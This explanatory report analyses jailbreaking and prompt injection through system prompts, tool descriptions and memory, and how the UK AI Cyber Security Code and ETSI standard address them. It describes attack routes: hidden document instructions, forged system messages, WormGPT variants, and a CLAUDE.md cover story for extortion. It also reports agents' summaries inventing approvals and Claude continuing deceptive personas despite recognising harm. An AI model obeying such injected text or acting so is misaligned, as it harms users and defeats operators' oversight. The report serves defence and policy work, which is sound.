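# Jailbreaking through system-level instructions, and how government cyber security codes address it

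## What a deployed language model is told, and by whom

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow, one piece at a time. Companies that build a product on one usually put a system prompt before the customer's question. This text sets the model's role, rules and context, and users usually don't see it. Many products also add descriptions of the software tools the model can call, notes stored from earlier conversations, and configuration files. The system prompt and these additions make up the model's system-level instructions.

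Attackers target those instructions because they control much of what the model does. An attacker may write, alter or imitate them, or get the model to disregard them, to get past the safeguards that the operator or the model's maker put in place. Governments have begun to treat this as a cyber security issue. The UK published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and the standards body ETSI based a technical standard on it. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) searched for policy documents that explicitly address system-level instructions and found only eight.

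### A council's planning assistant

The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to help put its Code into practice. In one of the guide's scenarios, which works well as an example here, a local council builds a chatbot on a publicly available model to give guidance on planning applications and handle them. The scenario is only one sentence long, so the tools and files below are illustrative.

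This chatbot involves three parties. The provider is the company that trained the model and serves it to others over the internet. The operator, here the council, builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt. The UK Code may class the operator as a Developer, a System Operator or both. The user is a resident with a question about an extension. The chatbot must handle applications as well as discuss them, so it needs tools, perhaps a search of the planning register and a function that records an application as valid. That makes it an agent, which is a system in which a model plans and acts through tools such as email, databases or code execution.

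### How one call is put together

Suppose the resident asks whether her extension needs permission and whether the council has received the drawings she sent last week. The model keeps no record between calls, so the council's software has to send it everything relevant each time, as one long sequence.

The answer also depends on rules that the provider trained into the model, which are not in that sequence. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, reserves the highest level of authority for rules that no operator or user can override (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

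The rest is text, and OpenAI's (2025) guide to the "harmony" format of its open-weight gpt-oss models shows how it fits together. Each message opens with a special marker, followed by a header that names a role, a second marker, the content, and a closing marker. The first message has the role "system" and holds general information such as the date and how much reasoning to do. The second has the role "developer", although most people call it the system prompt. It contains the council's rules, with a list of tools underneath. Each tool description is a comment above the function's name that explains to the model, in ordinary prose, what the function is for.

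The resident's question follows under the role "user". The operator chooses where the software puts stored memory and retrieved documents. The *Model Spec* describes the user role as covering input from end users or, as a catch-all, any data the model should have, so a paragraph of planning policy may appear under the same marker as the resident's question. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts to generate text.

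If the model generates a request to search the planning register, it then stops generating. The council's software runs the search, adds the result as a new message under the tool's name, and sends the whole sequence back to the model, including its reasoning so far. One question may need several of these rounds, and each can bring in text that nobody at the council has read.

Before any of this reaches the model, software converts it all, including the role markers, into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. The council's rule and a stranger's attachment therefore arrive in the same form, and only the markers and what the model learned about them in training keep the two apart. That separation is weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer a passage's source more from its style than from its marker.

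An operator can describe the output format it wants in the developer message, but OpenAI warns in its harmony guide that the description only influences the model. An operator that needs a guarantee must enforce the format in software while the model generates. A rule against giving legal advice, written in the same message, also influences the model without guaranteeing that it will comply.

### Who wrote each text, and how far to trust it

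| What shapes the answer | Who wrote it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules trained into the model | The provider | As the outer limit on everything below |
| The provider's system message | The provider | Fully |
| The system prompt | Council staff or a contractor | Fully, within the provider's limits |
| Tool descriptions | The council's developers, or the firm that sold it the planning software | As far as the council has checked them |
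| Memory | The model, summarising earlier conversations | No further than the text that went into the summary |
| The question | The resident, or whoever is typing | As a request, but not as proof of identity or permission |
| Planning policies | The council | As facts to apply |
| Drawings, statements and objections | Applicants, their consultants, neighbours | As material to report on, never as orders |
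| Tool results | Software, often passing on any of the above | As far as the text they carry |

Most of the right-hand column follows the *Model Spec*, which ranks instructions by source (an instruction hierarchy). Its 2025 edition gives tool results, quoted passages and the model's own earlier messages no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. OpenAI published a reorganised edition on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the ranking fundamentally unchanged, though "third-party manipulation" is now listed as a separate risk. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition also adds a subsection on how the model should use memories and other context to interpret what people want.

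Memory deserves more suspicion than it tends to get, because it looks like the system's own work. Agents that run for a long time replace most of their history with a summary, and the next instance works from that. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked such summaries against a record of what the agent had permission to do. In 0.1% and 1.3% of cases, summaries from two open-weight models stated approvals that nobody had given. These false approvals were rare, but they affected what the agents did. Replacing them with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48 runs. No attacker was involved. The council's assistant could similarly note that an officer had approved something when the officer had only asked about it.

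The markers are only as reliable as the software that writes them. According to OpenAI, a developer may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never generated. The model also cannot determine whether there is a user distinct from the developer. A "user" marker on the resident's question means that the council's software put it there, and the model cannot verify that it is accurate.

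### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its provider's or operator's safety rules forbid. Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model obeys as if it were an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content such as an email, a web page or a planning statement. A jailbreak can be recognised by whose rules the output breaks, and an injection by who wrote the text that the model acted on.

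Clear cases of jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection are easy to tell apart. A resident who coaxes the planning assistant into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, because the provider forbids that for everyone. A consultant who hides a line in a design statement, so that the assistant records an incomplete application as valid, has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The provider has no safety rule about planning, and the officer who opened the file did nothing wrong. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening model approves it.

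The programmer Simon Willison has argued for keeping "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" separate, and complained that people kept using the first term when they meant the second (Willison, 2024). Under his test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text together. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. His definition of jailbreaking covers only attacks on the safety filters built into the model, which leaves out attacks on an operator's safety rules. British official usage is wider. Neumann and colleagues describe the Code of Practice as giving guidance on the risks of jailbreaking system-level instructions, many of which come from the operator.

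Official definitions can also be too broad. The glossary in Sotiropoulos's guide defines prompt injection as the use of prompts that produce "unintended or harmful outputs", which also covers nearly every jailbreak. A council using that definition might filter what residents type but overlook what applicants upload.

An attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Suppose a resident types a message formatted as a new system prompt, and the assistant drops a safety rule in response. This is a jailbreak because the assistant dropped a safety rule, and a prompt injection because it treated a user's text as the operator's. Ye and colleagues classify such cases as both, and note that jailbreaking is the broader category because many jailbreaks don't involve impersonation. If the same trick only got the assistant to write a poem, against a council rule about staying on topic, it would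 be a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the assistant would not have broken a safety rule.

The other example comes from a real dispute. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts how the researcher Riley Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text and called it prompt injection. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned the label, and Willison joined in to explain the difference. Invisible text can be used for either kind of attack. If the resident copies a paragraph from a builder's website into the chat without knowing that it contains invisible characters, and the assistant obeys them, this is an injection, because the builder wrote the instruction and she is the victim. It is an injection even though the text arrived under the "user" marker. If she hid the characters herself to slip a forbidden request past a filter, it is a jailbreak.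 The tokens could be identical in both cases, so neither the model nor a filter that looks only at the tokens could distinguish them.

### Four ways for system-level instructions to fail

Anyone with an account at a provider, including a hostile operator, can write a system prompt that tells the model to abandon its restraint. This differs from an attack that slips untrusted text in beside trusted text, because the account holder is using the place that the provider set aside for operators. The provider therefore has to rely on its own training and checks to stop the attack. Some of the papers that Neumann and colleagues collected report that a jailbreak may need "nothing more than a specific system prompt".

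Someone may alter legitimate instructions. A system prompt is easy to edit, and changes take effect without retraining. Providers edit it to fix a misbehaving model quickly, so an unauthorised edit can look much like a routine one. If a contractor deleted the line that sends contested cases to a planning officer, those cases would no longer be referred, and residents could not see that the line was gone.

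Third-party text may reach the model as instructions. Suppose the council buys a connector for the planning register, and its software copies the supplier's tool description into the developer message. The description now has the same rank as the council's own rules. If the supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, adds a sentence about where to send applicants' details, the model can wrongly follow it even while ranking every source exactly as its provider intended. The error occurred when the software put the supplier's text in the developer message.

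Finally, text from a user or a document may override instructions that are still intact. The forged system message and the consultant's hidden line are both examples. This can also happen without an attacker. Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which models stop following their instructions in long conversations, or follow lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

These failures call for different checks. Comparing the council's system prompt with the approved version will reveal an alteration but not an override, because an override leaves the prompt's text unchanged.

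### An attack route, a defence and an asset

Research on system-level instructions has grown quickly, and its findings conflict. For *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues screened 923 records from 2022 to 2025, kept 287 papers, and sorted their claims about what such instructions can or cannot achieve. Their definition is slightly narrower than the one used here, covering natural-language prompts that people can issue and that persist across conversations, carry a level of privilege, or settle conflicts between prompts. On security, they found that researchers treat the instructions as a way to attack models, as a defence against malicious input, and as an asset that needs protection from theft or tampering.

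Each view has evidence behind it. Some papers report that defensive prompts reduce jailbreaks and block a significant portion of malicious inputs. Others find models unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety directives, and several report consistently high success in extracting system prompts that operators meant to keep secret. The review catalogues these claims but does not measure effects, so it does not show how much protection a well-written prompt provides. It concludes that a reader cannot reliably infer intent from the text of an instruction or predict the model's behaviour from it, though policymakers tend to assume that both are possible.

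One sentence in the council's system prompt can be a defence, information worth protecting, and a means of attack. For example, a sentence telling the assistant to ignore any commands it finds in uploaded documents is a defence as written. It is also worth protecting, because an applicant who extracts it learns which defence to work around. If a contractor quietly reverses it, it becomes an attack on every later application.

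## The UK Code of Practice and the ETSI standard

If a contractor quietly reverses the meaning of a sentence in a council's system prompt, the council needs a record showing who made the change and when. The UK Code of Practice only recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts. It does require an audit trail that covers prompts, but it is debatable whether that amounts to requiring such a log. The Code's other provisions also address system-level instructions only indirectly, since none of them mentions prompt injection or jailbreaking.

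### From guidelines to a European Standard

The Code builds on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC published in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines, which cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. They give prompt injection as an example of an attack specific to machine learning. The Code's eighth principle takes its title from their heading on documenting data, models and prompts.

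The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sought comments on a draft code from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It received 123 responses and answered them in its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). DSIT published the final text, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. The final text added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life.

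DSIT planned from the start to turn the Code into an international standard. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. In April 2025, ETSI's committee on securing AI, which ETSI says includes government bodies and cyber security experts, produced a technical specification, TS 104 223. After an approval procedure from September to December, the specification became a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard.

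The UK has apparently not yet updated its own Code to match. On the web page that introduces the Code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government promised to do so. The technology trade association techUK wrote on 15 January that the update was coming "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). In May 2026 the government's page still listed no update since publication.

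The delay matters little for now, because ETSI's provisions follow the UK's almost word for word. But ETSI renumbered them, which can mislead readers. For example, provision 5.4.1 of the Code concerns checks on inputs, while clause 5.4.1 of the ETSI standard concerns updates. ETSI also related the roles to those in the EU AI Act, widened the definition of a System Operator to include whoever maintains a system, and added two cross-references. One of these wrongly refers to the infrastructure clause for provisions on open source, which that clause does not contain.

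### Principles, roles and the force of "shall"

The first four principles concern design: staff awareness, security by design, threats and risks, and human responsibility. The next five concern development: assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. Principle 10 covers communication with users at deployment, principles 11 and 12 cover updates and monitoring, and principle 13 covers disposal.

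DSIT divides the people involved into five groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System Operators embed or deploy one in their own infrastructure, or do this for others under contract. Data Custodians control data permissions and are responsible for the data's integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and Affected Entities are people and technologies it affects only indirectly. Nearly all the duties fall on the first three groups. One organisation can hold several roles. The council builds and runs its planning assistant, so it is both a Developer and a System Operator. The provider that trained the model is also a Developer.

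In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The whole Code is voluntary, so even its requirements apply only to organisations that have decided to follow it. DSIT expects those organisations to meet at least every requirement. Sotiropoulos, in the implementation guide, expects them to follow the recommendations too, except any that don't apply to their type of model. A council that had ignored every recommendation could therefore pass an assessment based on DSIT's minimum, but not one based on the guide. Publication as a European Standard doesn't resolve this difference or make the text legally binding.

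The provisions below bear most directly on system-level instructions. "Both" means Developers and System Operators.

| UK Code | EN 304 223 | Who | Force | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5.1.2-2 | Both | Shall | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failure |
| 2.3 | 5.1.2-3 | Developers | Shall | Keep an audit trail that includes models, datasets and prompts |
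| 2.6 | 5.1.2-6 | Both | Shall | Give the system only the permissions its function needs, and assess their risks |
| 3.1 | 5.1.3-1 | Both | Shall; should | Analyse threats and manage risks (shall); cover attacks specific to AI (should) |
| 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | Both | Shall | Tell the next party down the chain about threats that Developers cannot resolve |
| 3.4 | 5.1.3-4 | Both | Should | Keep monitoring, since risk remains after controls |
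| 5.4.1 | 5.2.1-4.1 | Both, and Data Custodians | Shall | Check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model |
| 6.2 | 5.2.2-2 | Developers with an external API | Shall | Apply controls against attacks made through the API |
| 6.5 | 5.2.2-5 | Both | Shall | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans |
| 8.3 | 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Should | Log changes to system prompts and other configuration |
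| 9.1 | 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Shall | Test security before release |
| 9.2 | 5.2.5-2 | System Operators | Shall | Test before deployment, with Developers' support |
| 9.2.1 | 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers |
| 9.3 | 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Should | Share findings with System Operators |
| 9.4 | 5.2.5-4 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs don't expose non-public parts of the model or training data |
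| 9.4.1 | 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs don't give operators or users unintended influence |
| 11.2 | 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Should | Retest after a major update, as for a new model |
| 12.1 | 5.4.2-1 | System Operators | Shall | Log system and user actions |
| 12.2 | 5.4.2-2 | System Operators | Should | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| 12.3, 12.4 | 5.4.2-3, 5.4.2-4 | Both | Should | Monitor internal states where useful, and performance over time |

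The requirements in this list tend to be broader than the recommendations. The Code requires System Operators to keep logs but only recommends that they read them. It requires Developers to test for security before release but only recommends checking whether users can gain "unintended influence" over the system, which is the closest the Code comes to describing a jailbreak.

### Attacks that no provision names

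DSIT mentions indirect prompt injection in the Code's introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. None of the provisions use the term, and the Code does not mention jailbreaking. The same is true of the ETSI standard.

Provision 3.1 lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference among the attacks that threat modelling should address. Poisoning means planting malicious examples in training data, and the other two are ways of working out what the training data contained. These are mostly the provider's problem, because the council doesn't train any models. The list doesn't include the attack the council has most reason to fear, a sentence planted in an applicant's document.

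The council must still consider it, because the three attacks are only examples and the first sentence of 3.1 requires organisations to analyse threats in general. Provision 2.2 goes further by requiring systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which the glossary defines as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. Both prompt injection and jailbreaking fit that definition.

The word "withstand" makes provision 2.2 hard to assess. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they want, but the Code sets no maximum rate. Provision 3.4 adds that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. That fits the NCSC's later argument that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, but it leaves an assessor with no clear point at which a system fails 2.2. Although the Code doesn't say so, the sensible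 reading is probably that the council must take reasonable measures and plan for some attacks to succeed.

The sources differ on the wording of provision 3.4. In its response to the consultation, DSIT reported changing the provision from a "should" to a "shall", but the published Code and the ETSI standard both use "should". The response also places the documentation of training data under principle 7, whereas the Code places it under principle 8. The response may describe an earlier draft.

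Sotiropoulos uses the terms that the provisions leave out. Under provision 3.2, he warns that a chatbot that summarises documents may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, and that System Operators need to know this so they can add measures such as checks on PDF files. He rates the risk of indirect injection as high for a recruitment tool but low for a tool that summarises internal documents. The planning assistant is closer to the recruitment tool, since it reads documents from people who want a particular decision.

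Under 3.2 the council would then have to pass the warning on to its End-users, who include both residents and the planning officers who use the assistant. A resident can do little about text hidden in a neighbour's application. The warning is more useful to the officers, because they can open the original document before relying on a summary.

In the tables for principles 2, 3 and 9, the guide mentions jailbreaking in the examples for companies that build models, while the chatbot examples deal with prompt injection. One chatbot example uses the term "prompt injection" for an attack that bypasses safety measures with emoticons, which many researchers would call a jailbreak. A council that read only the chatbot examples would find jailbreaking named mainly in the advice on incident plans, which apply after an attack has worked.

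### Inputs and permissions

Provision 5.4.1 requires checks on data and inputs "when designing the model", and again when developers revise the model after user feedback or continuous learning. Read literally, this covers the period before release and later revisions, but not an applicant's attachment that arrives in between. Sotiropoulos extends the provision to inputs at run time and suggests sanitising users' prompts to reduce the risk of injection. His chatbot example under 5.4.1 does not mention uploaded documents, although he covers them under 3.2 and in testing. Sanitising software can strip hidden characters from a design statement, but it may miss an instruction written in ordinary English, which looks much like the rest of the text.

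Provision 2.6 helps the council more because it limits the damage even when the attack succeeds. It applies the principle of least privilege, giving a system only the permissions its task needs. Sotiropoulos notes that an attacker may coerce an agent into actions that nobody can fully predict, so the risk assessment should cover every possible state of the model, not just the intended ones. He suggests asking what would happen if the agent used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. He also suggests showing a security specialist all the agent's connections and permissions and asking what harm the specialist could do with them.

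The planning assistant's search tool is fairly harmless because the register is public. But a specialist could use the function that records applications as valid to keep validating incomplete ones. The council could remove that function, or let the assistant propose validations for an officer to approve. Sotiropoulos describes two levels of control under principle 4: a way to override actions of low or moderate impact, such as appointments, and manual approval for actions with high legal or reputational risk.

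Provision 6.2 matters more for the provider, which sells access to its model through an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The provider must apply controls against attacks made through the API. DSIT's example is a limit on the rate of requests, to hinder reverse engineering and poisoning. Rate limits also slow down someone who tries thousands of jailbreaks, but they don't stop a hostile customer whose first system prompt works. For providers, the guide adds tools that look for suspicious patterns of use, such as a second model that screens traffic.

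### Tests before release and after changes

Both the provider and the council have to test before the assistant goes live, the provider as Developer of the model and the council as Developer and System Operator of the chatbot. The Code doesn't specify which attacks to try. An earlier draft was more detailed, but DSIT cut it back after some respondents found it too prescriptive. DSIT also noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming (having people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses).

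Sotiropoulos says the chatbot's developers should test it against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of security risks, and concentrate on indirect injection through uploaded PDFs. The annual penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, should include the same attack. He suggests, for provision 9.4, checking whether the chatbot's answers reveal its prompt templates or configuration, although the provision refers only to the model and its training data.

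Provision 9.4.1 has a narrower gap because it concerns unintended influence by System Operators and End-users. The consultant who hides a line in a design statement may be neither, if the document reaches the assistant through the council's ordinary application form. A developer who tested only what residents can type would have followed the provision but missed this attack.

Provision 11.2 recommends new security tests for "major" updates after release. Sotiropoulos gives the example of moving a chatbot to a new major version of its underlying model, when automated tests should confirm that the chatbot's guardrails still work. The Code does not specify whether an edit to the system prompt counts as major. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, because deleting one line can remove a safeguard.

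Provision 3.1.1 gives the council a firmer reason to review such edits. It requires Developers and System Operators to carry out threat modelling and risk management when they add or update a setting or configuration option. Provision 8.3 refers to "system prompts or other model configuration", which implies that a system prompt is configuration. On that reading, the council must consider the security risk of every change to the prompt, even one that doesn't call for a full retest.

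### Who logs the council's system prompt?

Provision 2.3 requires an audit trail that includes the life-cycle management of prompts. A developer could hardly document a prompt's life cycle without recording changes to it, and Sotiropoulos evidently reads the provision that way, since his chatbot example for 2.3 puts the system prompt under version control. For 8.3, he adds the date of each change, the ID of the person who made it and a description. He also recommends alerting administrators when someone modifies a prompt template that implements a guardrail.

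A developer who wanted to do the minimum could answer that 8.3 would be redundant if 2.3 already required a change log. DSIT gave the two provisions different force, so the audit trail in 2.3 might mean something looser, such as a description of the prompts and how staff manage them. DSIT did not explain why it chose "should" for 8.3, and its consultation response calls the provision's contents "requirements". The guide's reading seems better, but a council would be wise to keep the log without waiting for a ruling, since version control is cheap and covers both provisions.

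Both provisions address Developers, which DSIT defines as anyone who creates or adapts an AI system. The council created this system, so it owes the duties for the prompt it writes, while the provider owes them for its own system message and configuration. A council might take "Developers" to mean only the provider, but the provider has no particular reason to know why the council changed its own prompt.

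If the council buys a finished chatbot and the supplier writes the system prompt, the supplier takes on the duties instead. The Code only says that Developers "may" make the log available to System Operators and End-users, so the council would need a contract clause to be sure of seeing it.

Roles are hardest to assign when a council buys a finished chatbot and edits its instructions through a settings page. Editing the instructions could count as adapting a system, which would make the council a Developer. But DSIT added the word "adapting" to reflect the open-source market, and may not have had settings pages in mind. ETSI's wider definition of a System Operator could instead cover the council, since updating the prompt could be part of a system's "ongoing maintenance". If the council is only a System Operator, neither 2.3 nor 8.3 applies to its edits, and the supplier may not know about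 them.

Provision 5.2 can fill that gap. It requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to track and secure their assets and control versions of them. The Code doesn't list system prompts as assets, but Sotiropoulos treats them as such. In his chatbot example, only certain staff can access the system prompt, access requires multi-factor authentication, and updates must go through an automated release process. With these controls, a contractor could not reverse the meaning of a sentence in the prompt without leaving a trace, whichever role the council holds.

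### Logs and incident plans

To trace the consultant's hidden line, the council needs records of what the assistant did, since a log of prompt changes won't help. Provision 12.1 requires these records. Sotiropoulos suggests keeping metadata such as timestamps, session IDs and response times. He advises against logging full prompts or responses unless the operator anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting.

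Data protection is a good reason for that advice, but following it makes an injection harder to investigate. An investigator could tell from metadata and a record of tool calls that the assistant validated an application at 10:14, but not which sentence led it to do so. The council could compensate by keeping the original documents in the planning file and logging which ones the assistant read.

The guide's examples for 12.2 include an alert when the number of failed queries passes a threshold, and a regular review of sessions in which users asked for a human or the chatbot failed repeatedly. These would catch some problems, but a successful injection may trigger neither, because the application goes through and the applicant has no complaint. An unusual number of validations, or validations of applications with missing drawings, would be a better signal for this assistant. The guide suggests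 no monitoring of internal states for the chatbot, because another party operates the model.

Under 6.5, Developers and System Operators must have an incident plan and a recovery plan, and must test both. Sotiropoulos describes a plan for a chatbot that responds to jailbreaking and other adversarial inputs by isolating the malicious queries and updating the input checks. If the provider's model becomes unreliable or unavailable, the chatbot switches to a backup provider or a local model, or to pre-written messages if neither is available. Model providers should be ready to restrict access temporarily, deploy a backup model and audit how customers have used the service.

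For recovery, he recommends backups of system prompts and prompt templates, and a way to turn off automated responses while staff restore the system. Restoring a backup fixes an altered prompt, but it doesn't help when a document has overridden an intact one, because the same document could do so again. In that case the council would have to remove the document, reduce the assistant's permissions or keep the function switched off.

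### Misuse of a model

The Code covers risks to AI systems, while the government addresses the risks that AI creates for others through separate work. DSIT therefore turned down requests for provisions on ethics, bias and safety, and pointed to the work of the AI Safety Institute, which had tested how robust AI systems' safeguards were. Sotiropoulos also puts the misuse of models out of scope, but says some of the guide's controls could help to reduce it, including human oversight, access control, threat modelling, rate limits, logging and the monitoring of prohibited uses.

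Jailbreaking falls on both sides of this boundary. An attack on the system is a security matter, but the harm often comes from what the attacker does with the output. If a resident gets the planning assistant to explain how to make a weapon, the council's data and planning decisions are unharmed, but people elsewhere are at risk. An organisation could read the exclusion as permission to leave that case to the provider. The exclusion clearly doesn't apply to the consultant's hidden line, because that line corrupts the council's own process.

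The exclusion is less strict in practice than its wording suggests. The guide includes jailbreaking in its tests and incident plans, and 4.5 recommends telling End-users which uses are prohibited. The same logging and access controls help both to secure the system and to limit harmful output. But an assessor who applied the scope strictly would check whether the assistant was secure and might never check what harmful material it could produce.

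### Adoption and the argument over a voluntary code

There is little evidence on how many organisations follow the Code. DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025), the government's collection page for this work, describes plans to encourage adoption across sectors but gives no figures. In its consultation response, DSIT reports a market study that found a significant number of firms offering services that correspond to parts of the Code. This suggests that councils could buy help, but does not show whether they do. Slovenia published its edition of the European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), in January, but publication does not show that organisations use the standard.

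Assurance is similarly undeveloped. Sotiropoulos left out any method for verifying conformity, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for that. ETSI refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for evaluating systems against the standard. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a certification scheme. For now, much of the checking falls to organisations that use external providers. Under 2.7, an organisation must carry out due diligence on an external provider and should make sure that the provider follows the Code. The guide advises simply asking cloud and model providers for evidence. If a large provider sends only its standard documentation, a small council has limited means to insist on more.

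Several respondents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory, and some wanted this done immediately. DSIT replied that 80% of those who answered had supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and that it would concentrate on the standard. It had also argued that regulation would burden companies, particularly smaller ones. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for a voluntary code than it looks, because the question asked whether respondents agreed with the proposed approach and did not offer a binding code as an alternative. Some respondents who wanted binding rules later may therefore have answered yes.

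Cost was the main practical objection. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial implications, though very few gave figures. DSIT replied, also without giving figures, that a successful attack would cost more than good security.

Respondents also disagreed about how much detail the Code should contain. DSIT wrote that a majority found the level sufficient, but the share was only 45%, and 32% wanted more. DSIT kept the provisions general to avoid being prescriptive and put the detail in the guide. As a result, most of the advice on prompt injection and jailbreaking is in the guide, whose examples are optional even for organisations that follow the Code.

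The Code is still voluntary, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. In January 2025 the government separately promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Those requirements might apply to the council's provider but would not cover the system prompt the council writes.

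## Attackers who write the system prompt themselves

Version control protects a system prompt only when its author means well. Attackers can write their own system prompts, because a criminal can open an account with a provider much as a council can.

### What API access adds

Someone typing into a chatbot controls only their own messages, while a customer with API access also writes the system prompt and the tool descriptions. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested the API version of Grok 4 against jailbreaks placed in the system prompt. It skipped that test for the web version because web users can't set a system prompt.

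Operators rank above users because they often have good reasons to change a model's defaults. A drugs charity may need a model to give frank information about doses that it would otherwise withhold. But the model can't check that the charity exists. A hostile operator can exploit this freedom, or go further and try to get the model to break the provider's rules.

Some hostile prompts instruct the model to play a character with no restrictions. Others claim the work is authorised. A prompt may also describe an ordinary product and leave out what makes it harmful. Prompts like this are probably the hardest to catch.

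### Criminal chatbots on other companies' models

The original WormGPT was a chatbot that its creator released on an underground forum in June 2023. It ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and cost €60 to €100 a month. It closed that August, on the day the journalist Brian Krebs identified the creator, but other sellers reused the name. Simonovich (2025) investigated two of their chatbots for the security company Cato Networks in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*.

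The sellers had advertised them on BreachForums, another underground forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers used both through the messaging app Telegram, where the older one had a channel with about 7,500 members. Simonovich asked each chatbot for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from Windows 11, and got both. He then jailbroke the chatbots to find out what they ran on.

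The February chatbot identified itself as Grok. Simonovich extracted its system prompt, which gave it a character and told it to bypass Grok's guardrails. He concluded that the seller was using xAI's API. A few days later he extracted a different prompt, in which the seller had tried to stop the chatbot from revealing its instructions. According to CyberScoop, the chatbot called itself uncensored but otherwise described its purpose in positive and uncontroversial terms.

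The October chatbot's prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the chatbot's answers included details of Mixtral's architecture. Simonovich was highly confident that the chatbot was based on Mixtral, and thought the seller had probably trained the model further on illicit data.

The chatbots' statements about themselves are weak evidence, because models sometimes misidentify themselves and Mixtral's architecture is public. The extracted prompts are better evidence, although Simonovich reports no confirmation from xAI or Mistral. If he is right, the February seller was selling a prompt and access to someone else's model. A ban would do little to stop such a seller, who could try the same prompt on another account.

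### A cover story in a configuration file

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a more damaging case. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. Within a month the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and more in a few cases.

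Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md for guidance on how its user wants it to work. The criminal claimed in this file that the work was network security testing under official support contracts. The file also listed attack methods and explained how to prioritise targets. It supplied this context in every interaction, so the criminal did not have to repeat the story. The criminal was both the operator and the user, so nobody had tampered with the file.

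It is unclear how much the cover story contributed, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the model refused the same requests without the file. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and stresses that Claude Code still decided how to enter networks and which data to take. Genuine security testers would give a similar explanation, and a model can't inspect their contracts either. But no security test involves writing ransom notes, so the story should have stopped working by that stage.

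Other attackers have since used standing instructions heavily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations that reused doctrine files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A Chinese-speaking espionage group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the previous one.

### A dating app with an ordinary prompt

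The same 2026 report covers a Chinese studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more. The studio also hired real people for video calls and other things the personas couldn't do, and there was roughly one real profile for every three AI ones.

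Anthropic writes that the system prompt read like that of an ordinary roleplay or companion product. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges investigators sampled. In a few, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

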